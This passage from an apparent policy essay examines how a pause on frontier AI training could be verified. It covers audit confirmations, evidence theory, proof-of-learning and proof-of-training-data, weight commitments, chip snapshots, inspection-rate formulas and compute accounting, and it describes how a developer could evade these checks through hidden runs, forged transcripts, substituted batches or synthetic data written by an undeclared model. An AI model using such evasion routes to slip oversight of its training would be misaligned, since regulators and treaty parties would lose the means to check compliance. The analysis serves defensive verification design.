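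Auditors also ask outsiders to confirm that something does not exist. IAASA gives the example of a side agreement with a customer that would affect when the company may count a sale as revenue. The customer would know about such an agreement because it would be a party to it. A verifier could similarly ask a cloud company whether it had rented any other chips to the developer.

This kind of confirmation is weaker for training than for debts. A supplier with an unpaid bill wants its money and keeps its own records, so a hidden debt tends to be discovered. A hidden training run in the developer's own building creates no such creditor. Outsiders may know how many chips or how much power they supplied, but often not how the developer used them. When the prover is a state, it may also control those outsiders.

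Two other audit rules would suit a pause agreement. The PCAOB does not let auditors base a conclusion about an important claim only on answers from the company's own staff. For most of what OpenAI and Anthropic said about their pauses in 2026, the public had only the companies' own statements. Auditors must also set a tolerable misstatement in advance, which is the largest error an account could contain without making the accounts as a whole seriously wrong. A pause agreement would need a similar figure for undeclared training, because a completeness test can make the amount that might be missing small, but can't normally reduce it to zero.

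The PCAOB adds that when auditors sample only part of an account, they should ordinarily tolerate less error in that part than in the whole account, to leave room for errors in the rest. Parties to a pause could do the same. If they could tolerate 10²³ FLOP of undeclared training in total, they should accept less than that from the chips the verifier monitors, because some hidden training might happen elsewhere.

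### Evidence that a developer would lose by training

An honest developer must be able to show something that a pause-breaker cannot. In the notation above, some piece of evidence e must be in S(A) but not in S(A, B). The pause-breaker did everything the honest developer did and then did more training, so e must be something that the extra training used up, damaged or changed.

A developer would lose some kinds of physical evidence by doing other training. If a verifier seals a rack of chips so that nobody can run them without breaking the seal, a developer that uses the chips can no longer show an intact seal. A full account of chip time is also evidence of this kind. A chip that is used for run B for an hour can't be used for run A in that same hour, so a developer that used some of its chip hours for B could not account for every hour of every chip with permitted work.

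*Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2004) proves a version of this condition that also covers evidence held by someone else. In its model, two parties sign a contract and later go to court. The court doesn't know what happened, and it orders one party to pay the other based on the documents the parties choose to show.

A document's value in the model depends on the situations in which it can exist. A debtor who has paid can show a receipt or a canceled check. If she has not paid, the creditor may have a bank notice that her check bounced. These documents are "positive evidence" because each can exist in only one of the two situations. The debtor may also have a friend who will testify that she paid, whether or not she did. Bull and Watson call such testimony a "cheap document", and it has no effect on what the contract can achieve.

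They then prove when a contract can leave a party better off in one situation, a, than in another, b. At least one of the following must be true:

- That party has positive evidence of a.
- The other party has positive evidence of b.

During a pause, a developer may either refrain from training or train in secret. An agreement can treat the developer better for refraining only if the developer has evidence that it would not have if it had trained, or if the other side has evidence that exists only when the developer has trained.

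A developer can produce a valid proof-of-learning for run A whether or not it also did run B in secret. The proof is therefore strong evidence about A, but no better than a press release as evidence about B. A transcript of run B would exist only if the developer had trained in secret, but the developer would hold it. An agreement could persuade the developer to reveal the transcript only by treating the developer at least as well for confessing as for staying quiet, which would defeat the agreement's purpose.

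If anything, this result understates how hard the verifier's task is. In the model, both parties know what happened and only the court has to be convinced. In a real pause, a rival company or state doesn't know whether run B took place, so it may not know what to look for. The condition is therefore best read as the minimum a verifier needs.

Evidence that a developer refrained from training does not have to be conclusive. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, study cases in which someone with private information chooses an action that produces a random signal, which may be related to what that person knows. Agreeing to surprise inspections would be such an action, because each inspection could expose a developer that is breaking the pause but would find no violation by an honest one. The subset argument no longer applies once secret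 training lowers the chance of passing, although the verifier then has to work out how much lower that chance is.

### Treating silence as guilt

Defenders of proofs of training might reply that a verifier can draw conclusions from what a developer fails to show. Economics offers some support for this. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal the quality of their goods even when no law requires it.

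Suppose ten sellers have goods of quality 1 to 10, and each can prove its quality for free. If they all stay silent, buyers will pay for the average, 5.5. The sellers with quality 6 to 10 can get a better price by proving it, so they do. The average quality among the silent sellers is now 3, so the sellers with quality 4 and 5 have a reason to prove theirs too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from proof, and buyers can take silence as a sign of the lowest quality. Economists call this unraveling.

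Unraveling starts when the seller with the best goods proves that they are the best. In a pause, the best developer is the one that trained least, and it can't prove that. Developers that trained more could prove that they did, but they don't want to. So unraveling never starts, and every developer shows the verifier the same thing.

If only one developer in ten had trained in secret, a verifier that assumed they all had would wrongly condemn the other nine. The assumption would also not deter secret training, because a developer that expects a guilty verdict whatever it does has no reason to stop.

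Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) describes a related problem with company managers who may or may not have received private information. When investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has none. A developer with a secret run can likewise pass for one that has no other runs to report. Verifying a pause is harder, because some of Dye's managers have good news they are glad to reveal, while an honest developer has no document to show that it did not do run B.

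The evidence a developer chooses to show can also mislead. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, find that hard evidence may mislead when the person presenting it has private information that is strong relative to the evidence's face value. This may apply to a developer that offers an impressive proof of run A and knows whether run B took place.

A verifier can learn something from a party's failure to produce a document if an innocent party would have one. In *State v. Simons*, a US case that Bull and Watson describe in their 2004 article, the state accused a man of selling spirits without a license. It offered no evidence that he lacked one, but the court held that his failure to produce a license was enough to conclude that he had none. An innocent seller would have had a license to show, but a developer that has refrained from training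 has no equivalent document.

The verifier could demand all records of any other training, as lawyers demand documents from the other side before a trial, but it couldn't check that the developer had complied. To do that, it would need to know whether there had been any other training, which is what it was trying to find out. Courts have the same problem. If a court could enforce every legitimate request for documents, it wouldn't matter which party held the evidence. But as Bull and Watson point out, a court that doesn't know what happened can't tell a refusal to hand over a document from a request for one that doesn't exist.

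Treating silence as guilt therefore works only where the verifier already knows that a record should exist. If a developer declares a run and then refuses to let the verifier recheck it, the refusal should count heavily against the developer. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. Agreements should include such a rule because it makes obstructing agreed checks risky, but it does not reveal a run that the verifier has no reason to suspect.

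### Requiring a proof for every deployed model

Another possible rule would bar developers from offering a model to customers without a valid proof of how it was trained. A developer could still train in secret, but to sell the resulting model it would have to show a transcript. A true transcript would reveal the forbidden training, so the developer would need a false one.

The rule is an improvement because it turns an omission, which proof-of-learning can't detect, into a false statement, which it might. It also gives outsiders some evidence, since somebody must have trained any model on public sale, and outsiders can test what it can do. If it is far more capable than the developer's declared training could explain, they have grounds for an investigation. The rule also reduces the profit from breaking a pause, which should matter a good deal to a commercial company.

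The proof would have to withstand a stronger opponent than the one Jia and colleagues considered, because the developer would know the true transcript and might spend heavily to disguise it. Shavit described this problem as strictly harder than proof-of-learning.

The rule also covers only models that the developer deploys. A developer can use a model internally, to write code or do research, without selling it. Some of the risks that led to the pauses of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, came from this kind of use. Even if a developer never uses the model, it can learn from a secret run which methods work and apply them later. A state that wanted a model for its military or intelligence services might never have planned to sell it.

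If the developer waits until after the pause to release the model, the verifier will at best discover the violation after the developer has gained its lead. A rule about official products also does not cover copies of the model. Shavit notes that once someone has trained a model in breach of an agreement, others can copy its weights without detection and run it on consumer hardware.

### Committing to the weights before the pause

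A developer could also publish hash commitments to all its models and checkpoints on the day a pause begins. Since nobody can predict the exact weights a future run will produce, the developer couldn't later pass off weights from secret training as ones it had committed to before the pause.

Commitments are most useful when the developer must also provide a proof for every deployed model. The cluster in the earlier example has 10,000 chips and can do about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. Suppose that a week after the pause ends, the developer releases a model with a valid proof of a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and none of the checkpoints in the proof matches a commitment from before the pause. The cluster could have done only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those seven days, which leaves 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 60% of the run, unaccounted for. The developer may have trained during the pause, used chips that the verifier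 didn't know about, or left some checkpoints out of its commitments, and it would have to explain which.

This also gives the developer a good reason to make its list of commitments complete. If the developer leaves out a checkpoint from legitimate work, it may later appear to have trained that model during the pause.

But the inference works only if the developer releases the model soon after the pause and the verifier has a reliable figure for the developer's computing capacity. The longer the developer waits, the more training it could have done legitimately since the pause ended, and the less the verifier can infer from the release. If the developer never releases the model, the verifier has nothing to compare with the commitments.

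The subset argument still applies to commitments during the pause. Someone who breaks the pause can train a copy and, like someone who complies, show that all their committed files are unchanged.

Shavit suggested that early commitments could also make it much harder for a developer to invent a training history that matches its final weights. The developer would have to commit to its data and settings at the start of a run, before it knows what weights the run will produce. This would strengthen the checks on declared runs, but Shavit did not see an obvious way to extend it to reinforcement learning, where much of the training data doesn't exist until the model attempts its tasks.

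### Logging everything on every chip

A final reply is that every AI chip could keep a log of all its work that the developer could not alter, delete or withhold. If this worked, it would meet the condition that the other replies don't, because only an honest developer could show a complete set of logs with no trace of run B.

Proofs of training would still be useful in such a system. Shavit proposes using chips that occasionally record the weights held in their memory. When inspectors find recorded weights on a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for them. Proving which runs took place helps show that no forbidden run did. The verifier can treat a missing transcript as a sign of guilt here because it already knows that some computation produced the weights.

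However, the argument now depends mainly on the hardware rather than the proof. The verifier has to know that it has found every chip, that nobody has interfered with the logs, and that it can use them to tell training from other work. Even a perfect proof-of-learning would not establish any of this. Shavit conceded that, without a reliable way to tell large-scale training from other heavy computing, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer allowed the verifier to monitor.

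## What can be proved absent from a single declared run

A record of one training run can show that certain data played no part in that run, though it can't show that the developer did no other runs. Authors and publishers want this assurance about their copyrighted work, and a regulator might want it about material on hacking. The proof works by accounting for the whole calculation that produced the model.

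### Accounting for every update

Suppose a verifier has a model's finished weights, knows that the starting weights were random, and holds a committed list of the training batches in order. If U stands for one training step with the declared settings, the run is a chain:

w(1) = U(w(0), B(1)), w(2) = U(w(1), B(2)), …, w(T) = U(w(T−1), B(T))

If the verifier repeats every step and gets exactly the same weights, the random start, the batches and the settings fully determine the model. If no batch contains a certain book, the model can be produced without it.

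The verifier already holds the finished weights, so the subset argument doesn't apply here. An undeclared batch in the run would have changed those weights, and training on the declared batches alone would not reproduce them.

Checking a shop receipt is similar. If the listed prices add up to the total, the total can't include another item. But different goods could have come to the same total, and researchers disagree about whether different data can produce the same weights.

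The check is also expensive, because ruling out even a single book means repeating every step of the run.

### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for a check that needs less computation but can reveal large differences between the data a developer reports and the data it used. They call any protocol that does this reliably a proof-of-training-data. The verifier must very probably accept a true report and reject a false one, even if the prover used as much computation as feasible to produce the false report. Like Shavit's proof-of-training-transcript, this is harder to achieve than proof-of-learning.

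The prover hands over its training transcript, which could be false in several ways:

- The prover left out some of the data it reported (data subtraction).
- The prover also trained on data it didn't report (data addition).
- The transcript joins parts of two separate runs.
- The transcript lists different data that would lead to the same finished weights.

To prevent the prover from finding different data to fit the weights, Choi and colleagues make the start of the run depend on the data. The prover hashes every training example, adds a number r of its own choice, and hashes the whole list again:

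s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

A public random number generator then turns s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example changes s, which gives different starting weights and an unrelated order. The prover has to fix its data before it knows the weights, so it can't tailor the data to them. An honest developer can still do several runs on the same data by changing r. Deriving the starting weights from s is safer than only testing whether they look random, since a dishonest prover might find convenient weights that pass the test.

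### Testing what the model has memorized

The other checks rely on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on better than new text of the same kind. Choi and colleagues measure this with a simple score:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on example d

Loss measures how badly the model with weights W predicts a text, so a high score means the model predicts d unusually well. The score is near zero before the model trains on d, jumps just afterwards, and then fades as training continues. In a true transcript, the examples from each stretch of training should score highest at the next checkpoint. If a prover made up a checkpoint instead of training to it, this pattern is missing.

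Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, because their developer had published the exact order of the training data. On average, the score peaked where the data and the checkpoint matched. The effect faded towards the end of training in the smallest Pythia model but remained clear in the largest, which is encouraging for a method meant for much larger models.

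The same score can show whether the prover skipped some of the reported data. The verifier measures how much each example's score rose between two checkpoints and sets a cutoff that a tenth of the held-out examples fall below. If the prover had skipped a stretch of data, about a tenth of the examples in that stretch would fall below the cutoff too. If it had trained on all of them, far fewer would. If 3% do, the prover skipped at most 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, of the stretch. Choi and colleagues tested this with none, 5%, 50% and 95% of the data left out. Using only 1% of the examples, they could consistently tell the stretch with nothing left out from the others.

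Adding unreported data matters more for a pause, and the memorization score can't detect it because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. In one trial, Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one of the 18 stretches, and the score showed nothing unusual. In another, they added 5% more data as computer code. Both additions moved the weights further than in neighboring stretches, so the verifier knew where to retrain and compare. The extra web text was about 3% of the whole run and the code about 0.3%, so for this small model the check detected fairly small additions. A prover that dropped an equal amount of reported data to hide the extra movement would risk failing the test for skipped data.

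The tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. They measure the loss four times on each example in a 1% sample, and each measurement takes about a third of the compute needed to train on that example (4 × 1% ÷ 3). Retraining the suspicious stretches takes additional compute.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses small additions of data to a few stretches of training and can't detect the addition of just one copyrighted work. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. For a declared run of ordinary training, the method therefore gives some evidence that the developer didn't add large amounts of data, but not that it added none.

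The tests stopped every attack on proof-of-learning published at the time, but they have no general proof of security. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, June 2026) tried a more adaptive attack on proof-of-training-data, proof-of-learning and a third method, and all three methods failed in at least one setting. The paper's own method repeats parts of the run and compares gradients instead of weights. It caught every attack tried, and in tests with fixed training settings it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. However, it aims to catch only deviations that make a detectable difference to the gradients, and some small changes to the data will not make one.

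### Different data, nearly the same weights

The question of whether a log can prove that a developer didn't use certain data first came up in privacy law. Under European rules, people can ask a company to delete their data, and a model may have memorized some of it. Removing the data's influence from the model is called machine unlearning. The developer can retrain the model from scratch without the data, or save computing by adjusting the existing weights until they resemble those of a retrained model. The person who asked may want proof of the removal.

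In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue that neither the finished weights nor a log of the training can provide it. Their argument starts from the fact that each training step uses the average gradient over a batch. Averages over large batches from the same source tend to be close to each other, even when the batches have no example in common. If g is the average gradient for a batch of b examples, μ the average over the whole source, and σ² a measure of how much single examples vary, then

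probability that g is at least ε away from μ ≤ σ² / (b × ε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the probability that a batch falls more than ε from μ is at most 10% for 1,000 examples and at most 1% for 10,000. Two batches within ε of μ differ by at most 2ε. With large enough batches, a log that lists one set of data could therefore pass as a log of training on another.

Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They looked for batches that left out a chosen example but led to almost the same next checkpoint. With batches of 1,000, the difference was about 10⁻⁶, before adding hardware noise. Even when they drew the substitute batches from only 1,000 examples instead of the full 60,000, the difference stayed below 10⁻⁴.

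A company could therefore leave its model unchanged, replace some batches in the log, and claim to have unlearned the data. Like a developer that breaks a pause, it has the full record of the original training to work from. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure a company follows, and that outsiders must be able to audit it. A later paper, *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025), also finds that definitions based on comparison with a retrained model are "generally not auditable", and proposes statistical tests of the model's outputs instead.

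### Denying that a model used an example

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) turned the same idea into a defense against accusations. Membership inference tests guess from a model's behavior whether a particular example was in its training data. When a test points to an example, the model's owner can answer with what Kong and colleagues call a proof of repudiation, a training log that doesn't contain the example but leads to almost the same model.

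An owner can usually produce such a log even for an example that it used in training. Kong and colleagues made logs for examples that the model had trained on, and obtained valid ones for at least 98.8% of the examples in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in a collection of small photographs. The log is therefore weak evidence that the owner didn't use the example, though it does show that a membership test doesn't settle the matter either.

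The method fails for unusual examples. If nothing else in the training data pushes the weights in a similar direction, the owner can't find a substitute. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of classifier. A developer might therefore find it easier to deny using an ordinary news article than the only document of its kind.

### The case for exact reproduction

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They asked whether different data could produce exactly the same checkpoint, not just a similar one. They found conditions that rule this out at a given step and that a verifier can check efficiently on the actual weights. Every checkpoint they sampled met these conditions, including ones that would have counted as forgeable under the earlier definition.

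The two groups defined success differently. An error of 10⁻⁶ counts as a success only if the verifier allows small differences. Baluta and colleagues also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably. In a talk about the work, Baluta suggested that courts could use such a test to settle copyright disputes over training data.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, note that the proof covers only the existing attacks, which take their substitutes from the rest of the training set. For a standard kind of network that trains on one example at a time, they proved that no other data, from any source, can give an identical gradient. With larger batches, there can be infinitely many alternatives, just as 4 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 7. But the substitutes must also be valid data,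 and a digital image, for example, can contain only certain pixel values. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find valid substitutes and conjecture that there is none.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this for simple models. It proves that the set of examples that could exactly replace a given one has "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen example has zero probability of being in it. The set stays small even if the verifier allows a slight error. Substitutes are therefore rare, but a forger who searches for one instead of picking at random might still find it.

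### How the tolerance decides

Whether Thudi and colleagues or Baluta and colleagues are right in practice depends on δ, the largest difference the verifier accepts between its own result and the recorded checkpoint. Suliman and colleagues measured how large δ must be for honest records to pass, using four small models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. They repeated each training step ten times and compared the resulting differences with those caused by substituted data.

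For a digit classifier, honest repeats differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same chip and about 10⁻⁷ on a different type of chip. Fixing the order of the operations reduced the difference to zero on the same type of chip but raised it to about 10⁻⁶ between types. Replacing a whole batch caused errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in most settings. A verifier that had measured the honest error properly would have caught these substitutions easily.

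The margin was smaller with bfloat16, a number format with fewer digits that speeds up training. Honest errors were larger, and replacing a whole batch produced errors only about 100 times as large as the honest ones. When the prover had to replace just one example in a batch of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than an honest one. This matters because developers commonly use such formats for large models, and because a single example is what an author or a privacy regulator would ask about.

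| Tolerance δ | An honest record | A record with substituted data |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Passes if the verifier can reproduce every number exactly | Fails with every known method that uses valid data |
| Just above the honest error | Passes if the verifier measured the error for the right chips | Usually fails, but replacing a single example may succeed |
| Far above the honest error | Passes | May pass |

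Choosing δ is harder than it looks from the table, because the error depends on the type of chip. In an example from Suliman and colleagues, a verifier measures an error of 10⁻⁸ on its own chips and sets δ to that value. An honest developer that trained on another type of chip could have an error 100 times as large, and the verifier would wrongly reject its record. A cautious verifier would raise δ, but then a dishonest developer's record could also contain larger errors without being rejected.

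Suliman and colleagues consider a tolerance of zero unrealistic when the original hardware isn't available. That is a fair objection in a copyright case, where a court has to rely on whatever records the company kept, but the parties to a pause can agree beforehand on the chips, software and order of operations for every permitted run. Srivastava and colleagues used rounding logs to get exact matches between different types of chip, though only for small models. The parties should therefore require exact reproduction wherever they can, and treat an approximate match as evidence only about large amounts of data.

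### Newer proofs of non-use

A zero-knowledge proof could show that data was absent without revealing the rest of the training set. Sun and Zhang, in *PoT*, proposed a protocol that includes a proof of whether a specific example was in the training data. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, from Delft University of Technology, timed a similar system on a table of credit card customers with up to 23 columns. Checking whether one record belonged to the data took 4.5 milliseconds, however large the dataset was. Most of the time went to proving the training, which took about three seconds for a single step, even on this tiny problem.

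Other researchers avoid that cost by examining only the finished model. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the developer proves the result of a membership test on a given text. The test uses the model's predictions for the words it found least likely, and the proof reveals only whether the score passes a threshold. Liang and colleagues' method could support a similar check that uses the model's loss on a text as the sign of memorization. Both would prevent a developer from lying about the score. But a model can train on a text without memorizing it, so a score that shows little sign of memorization doesn't prove that the text was absent from training. These proofs are much weaker than a full recomputation.

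*ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to datasets that an authority has approved. It doesn't verify the whole training process, so it requires less computation but is less useful for checking whether any other data went in.

Even an exact proof of every step wouldn't settle all unlearning claims. A company could retrain on substitute data chosen to imitate the effect of the deleted data. The proof would be valid and wouldn't include the deleted data, but that data's influence would remain. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defenses against two known methods of this kind. Thudi and colleagues had already suggested a more general remedy, controlling where the training data comes from.

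### Data from an undeclared model

The source of the data matters even more for a pause than for unlearning. A verifier may establish beyond doubt that a developer trained a model from a random start on a certain list of data, but this doesn't show what else the developer trained. An undeclared model may have written some of the data on the list.

Developers often train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models produced. Suppose a developer secretly uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the model from the earlier example, which has 100 billion weights, and then has it write 100 billion tokens of text. The writing adds only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, because inference takes about a third as much computing per token as training. The developer then declares a small run that trains a model with 10 billion weights on this text. By the usual rule, the declared run takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth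 of the secret training.

The verifier could repeat the declared run and match every number. The starting weights would be random, the hashes would match, and the exact reproduction would rule out unlisted data. The declaration of this run would be correct, even though the developer had carried some of what it gained from the secret run into this one. Choi and colleagues list hidden earlier models among the things a verifier may want to detect, but they have in mind a run that starts from an earlier model's weights. Checking the starting weights can reveal that kind of reuse, but not an earlier model's influence through the training data.

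A verifier can close part of this gap by asking for the history of the data as well as the weights. If the developer committed to a dataset before the pause began, no model trained during the pause can have written it. If the developer says a declared model wrote the text, the verifier can rerun that model on the same inputs and compare the results. This would also help with reinforcement learning, where the model in training produces much of the data.

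New data from outside is harder to check. A developer may say that it bought text from contractors or gathered it from the web during the pause. The verifier can ask the suppliers, but may be unable to tell from the text whether a person or an undeclared model wrote it.

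## Accounting for every chip so that little room is left

An undeclared model can write training data only if some chips were free to train it. A verifier that can't trace every text to its author can therefore compare how much computing the chips could have done during the pause with how much went to work it has checked. Shavit based his proposal on this idea. A developer shows that it did no forbidden training run partly by showing what its chips did instead.

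The limit on hidden training is

hidden training ≤ (declared capacity − verified use) + capacity of undeclared chips

Declared capacity is the most computing that the chips on the developer's list could do in the period. Verified use is the part of that capacity that the verifier has confirmed was either idle or used for permitted work. The difference is unaccounted capacity. Chips missing from the list add their full capacity to that difference, because nobody has checked their work.

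If the listed chips could do 100 units of computing, the verifier has confirmed how 95 were used, and missing chips could do at most 3, then the developer can have hidden at most 8 units of training. To avoid setting this limit too low, the verifier should estimate capacity on the high side and verified use on the low side.

Proof-of-learning becomes useful again here because a developer that trains in secret on a listed chip can explain the missing hours only by claiming more permitted work than it did, and Jia and colleagues designed their protocol to catch that lie. If faking a record of ten chip-hours of work takes ten chip-hours, the developer gains nothing by faking it. Later researchers found forgeries that take less computation, and these directly threaten the accounting of chip-hours.

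### Declared and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into declared and undeclared uses of chips. For declared uses, the verifier checks that the developer did the work it described and that the rules allowed it. For undeclared uses, the verifier checks that the listed data centers did nothing else and that no large group of chips is missing from the list. If all of this holds, no large forbidden use of chips can have happened.

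A developer trying to cheat will look for the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues assume that the whole system is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is. They also warn that a little hidden work in listed data centers and a few unlisted chips could add up to a large training run, so they suggest halving the amount each check may miss.

### Snapshots, transcripts and a list of chips

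Shavit's system has three parts. In the first, firmware on the chip (the built-in software that controls the hardware) copies the weights in memory at random moments. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy, or snapshot, contains only a piece of the model. The developer stores the snapshot, while the firmware either records its hash on the chip or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The random timing prevents the developer from preparing for a snapshot. Since training changes the weights at every step, even one piece of them points to a particular stage of a particular run.

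Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, either in the data center or at a neutral site. They compare each chip's serial number with the list, read the recorded hashes, and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, so his scheme relies on tampering causing physical damage that an inspector would notice.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that monitoring from within a chip would need firmware that can prove its own integrity and tamper-resistant ways of reading the data, and that neither is available yet. Many chips already in use may never be suitable for this. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

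Training transcripts must then account for the snapshots. To keep a transcript's contents secret, the developer first gives the verifier only hashes of it. The developer then loads the transcript onto a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The cluster compares the files with the hashes, repeats selected training steps, and tests whether the result contains the piece of the weights taken from the chip. It outputs only "passed" or "failed". The developer has to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because a piece of the weights doesn't reveal the size of the run it came from. Nobody has yet shown that such checks would work against a developer that has the true transcript.

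The last part is a directory of who owns each chip. Shavit thought this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips in 2023, meaning chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller. Monitors would count the chips at the factory, follow them through packaging and delivery, and record each chip's identity number under its owner's name. Owners would report sales and losses. The random inspections would also test the directory, because a developer that had secretly sold a chip could not show it to inspectors.

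This part is the closest of the three to existing practice, but only pieces of it are in place. Export controls already require some tracking, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that cloud companies' existing records cover the core figures a regulator would need. But Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, still lists checking companies' stocks of chips among the things that nearly all proposals for slowing AI would require. Verifiers would also have to look for chips missing from the directory by other means, such as the national electricity accounts examined in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026).

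### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a share q of the chips would reveal a violation and inspectors examine n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips would reveal a violation when inspected, inspecting 100 chips gives about a 63% chance of finding a violation, and inspecting 230 gives about a 90% chance. These odds should deter a covert adversary.

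Shavit's formula works out q from the size of the run and then solves for the number of inspections:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each inspection period
- p is the desired probability of catching the run
- H is the amount of training to catch, in FLOP
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
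- C is the number of chips the developer owns
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip records per day
- Tₘ is the length of an inspection period in days
- ln is the natural logarithm and e its base, about 2.718

H ÷ (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the work in the time available, running at full speed without losses. Dividing by C gives that number as a share of all the developer's chips. The factor 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ) is the chance that a chip records at least one snapshot during an inspection period.

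Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about as fast as an Nvidia H100. The verifier wants a 90% chance of catching 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of forbidden training spread over a year. The work takes about 115,000 chip-days, so the developer must use at least 314 chips, or 0.31% of its total. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip records an average of three per 30-day inspection period, and 95% of chips record at least one. Inspecting a randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of exposing the run. The verifier needs 771 inspections a year, or about 64 in each period, which covers less than 1% of the chips.

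Shavit wrote the formula for rules that permit training up to a limit, H. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit is no evidence of a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. His guarantee therefore counts only snapshots from beyond the limit and covers only runs of at least twice the limit. In the example, the limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the guarantee starts at about 2 × 10²⁵. To cover runs of 9.9 × 10²⁴, the verifier would have to halve H, which would raise inspections to about 1,540 a year. If a pause bans all training, any snapshot from a secret run is evidence, so H is the size of the run that the verifier wants to catch.

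Smaller runs take far more inspections to find. Over a two-week pause, with the same chips and snapshot rate, the formula gives about 60 inspections to catch a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP but about 3,700 to catch one of 10²³ FLOP. Shavit calculated that, over a full year, catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take 24,300 inspections, or nearly a quarter of the 100,000 chips.

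A developer would gain little by spreading the run over a different number of chips. Fewer chips would have to work for longer and so face more rounds of inspection. Even when Shavit stretched a run to 100 times its original length, the probability of catching it fell by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time raised that probability.

He also estimated that monitoring ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would require some 232,000 inspections a year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of chips has probably outgrown this estimate, since Baker and colleagues cite a figure of nearly four million data center chips shipped by Nvidia in 2023 alone. Inspections would have to increase in proportion.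 If several companies might pool their chips for one run, the verifier also has to sample from all their chips as though they had a single owner.

### Measuring how much the chips did

Random inspections give the verifier a chance of catching a secret run. To put an upper limit on hidden training, the verifier must also add up the verified work and compare the total with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting and explains why the two figures may differ even for an honest developer. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

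Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical maximum that goes into useful calculation, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. Around 50% is common in training. They describe three ways to do the accounting despite this variation:

- The verifier counts the hours the chips were active and subtracts the hours the declared work should have taken if the developer ran it efficiently.
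- It estimates the total number of operations from measurements such as power use and subtracts those that the declared work needed.
- It counts active hours and accepts only those in which the chips' physical behavior, such as the pattern of their power use, fits a piece of work it has checked.

When the verifier counts hours, the result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Suppose a developer declares 10²⁶ FLOP of permitted training on chips that can each perform at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The training takes about 56 million chip-hours at 50% utilization and about 69 million at 40%. If the verifier assumes 50% but an honest developer managed only 40%, about 14 million chip-hours, a fifth of the developer's total, will look suspicious. If the verifier assumes 40% but the developer secretly managed 50%, the developer can use those 14 million chip-hours for hidden work. Baker and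 colleagues would have the verifier assume high utilization and, where necessary, help the developer reach it. That seems the right choice for a pause, because a false alarm leads to more questions, whereas assuming too low a utilization could hide a whole run.

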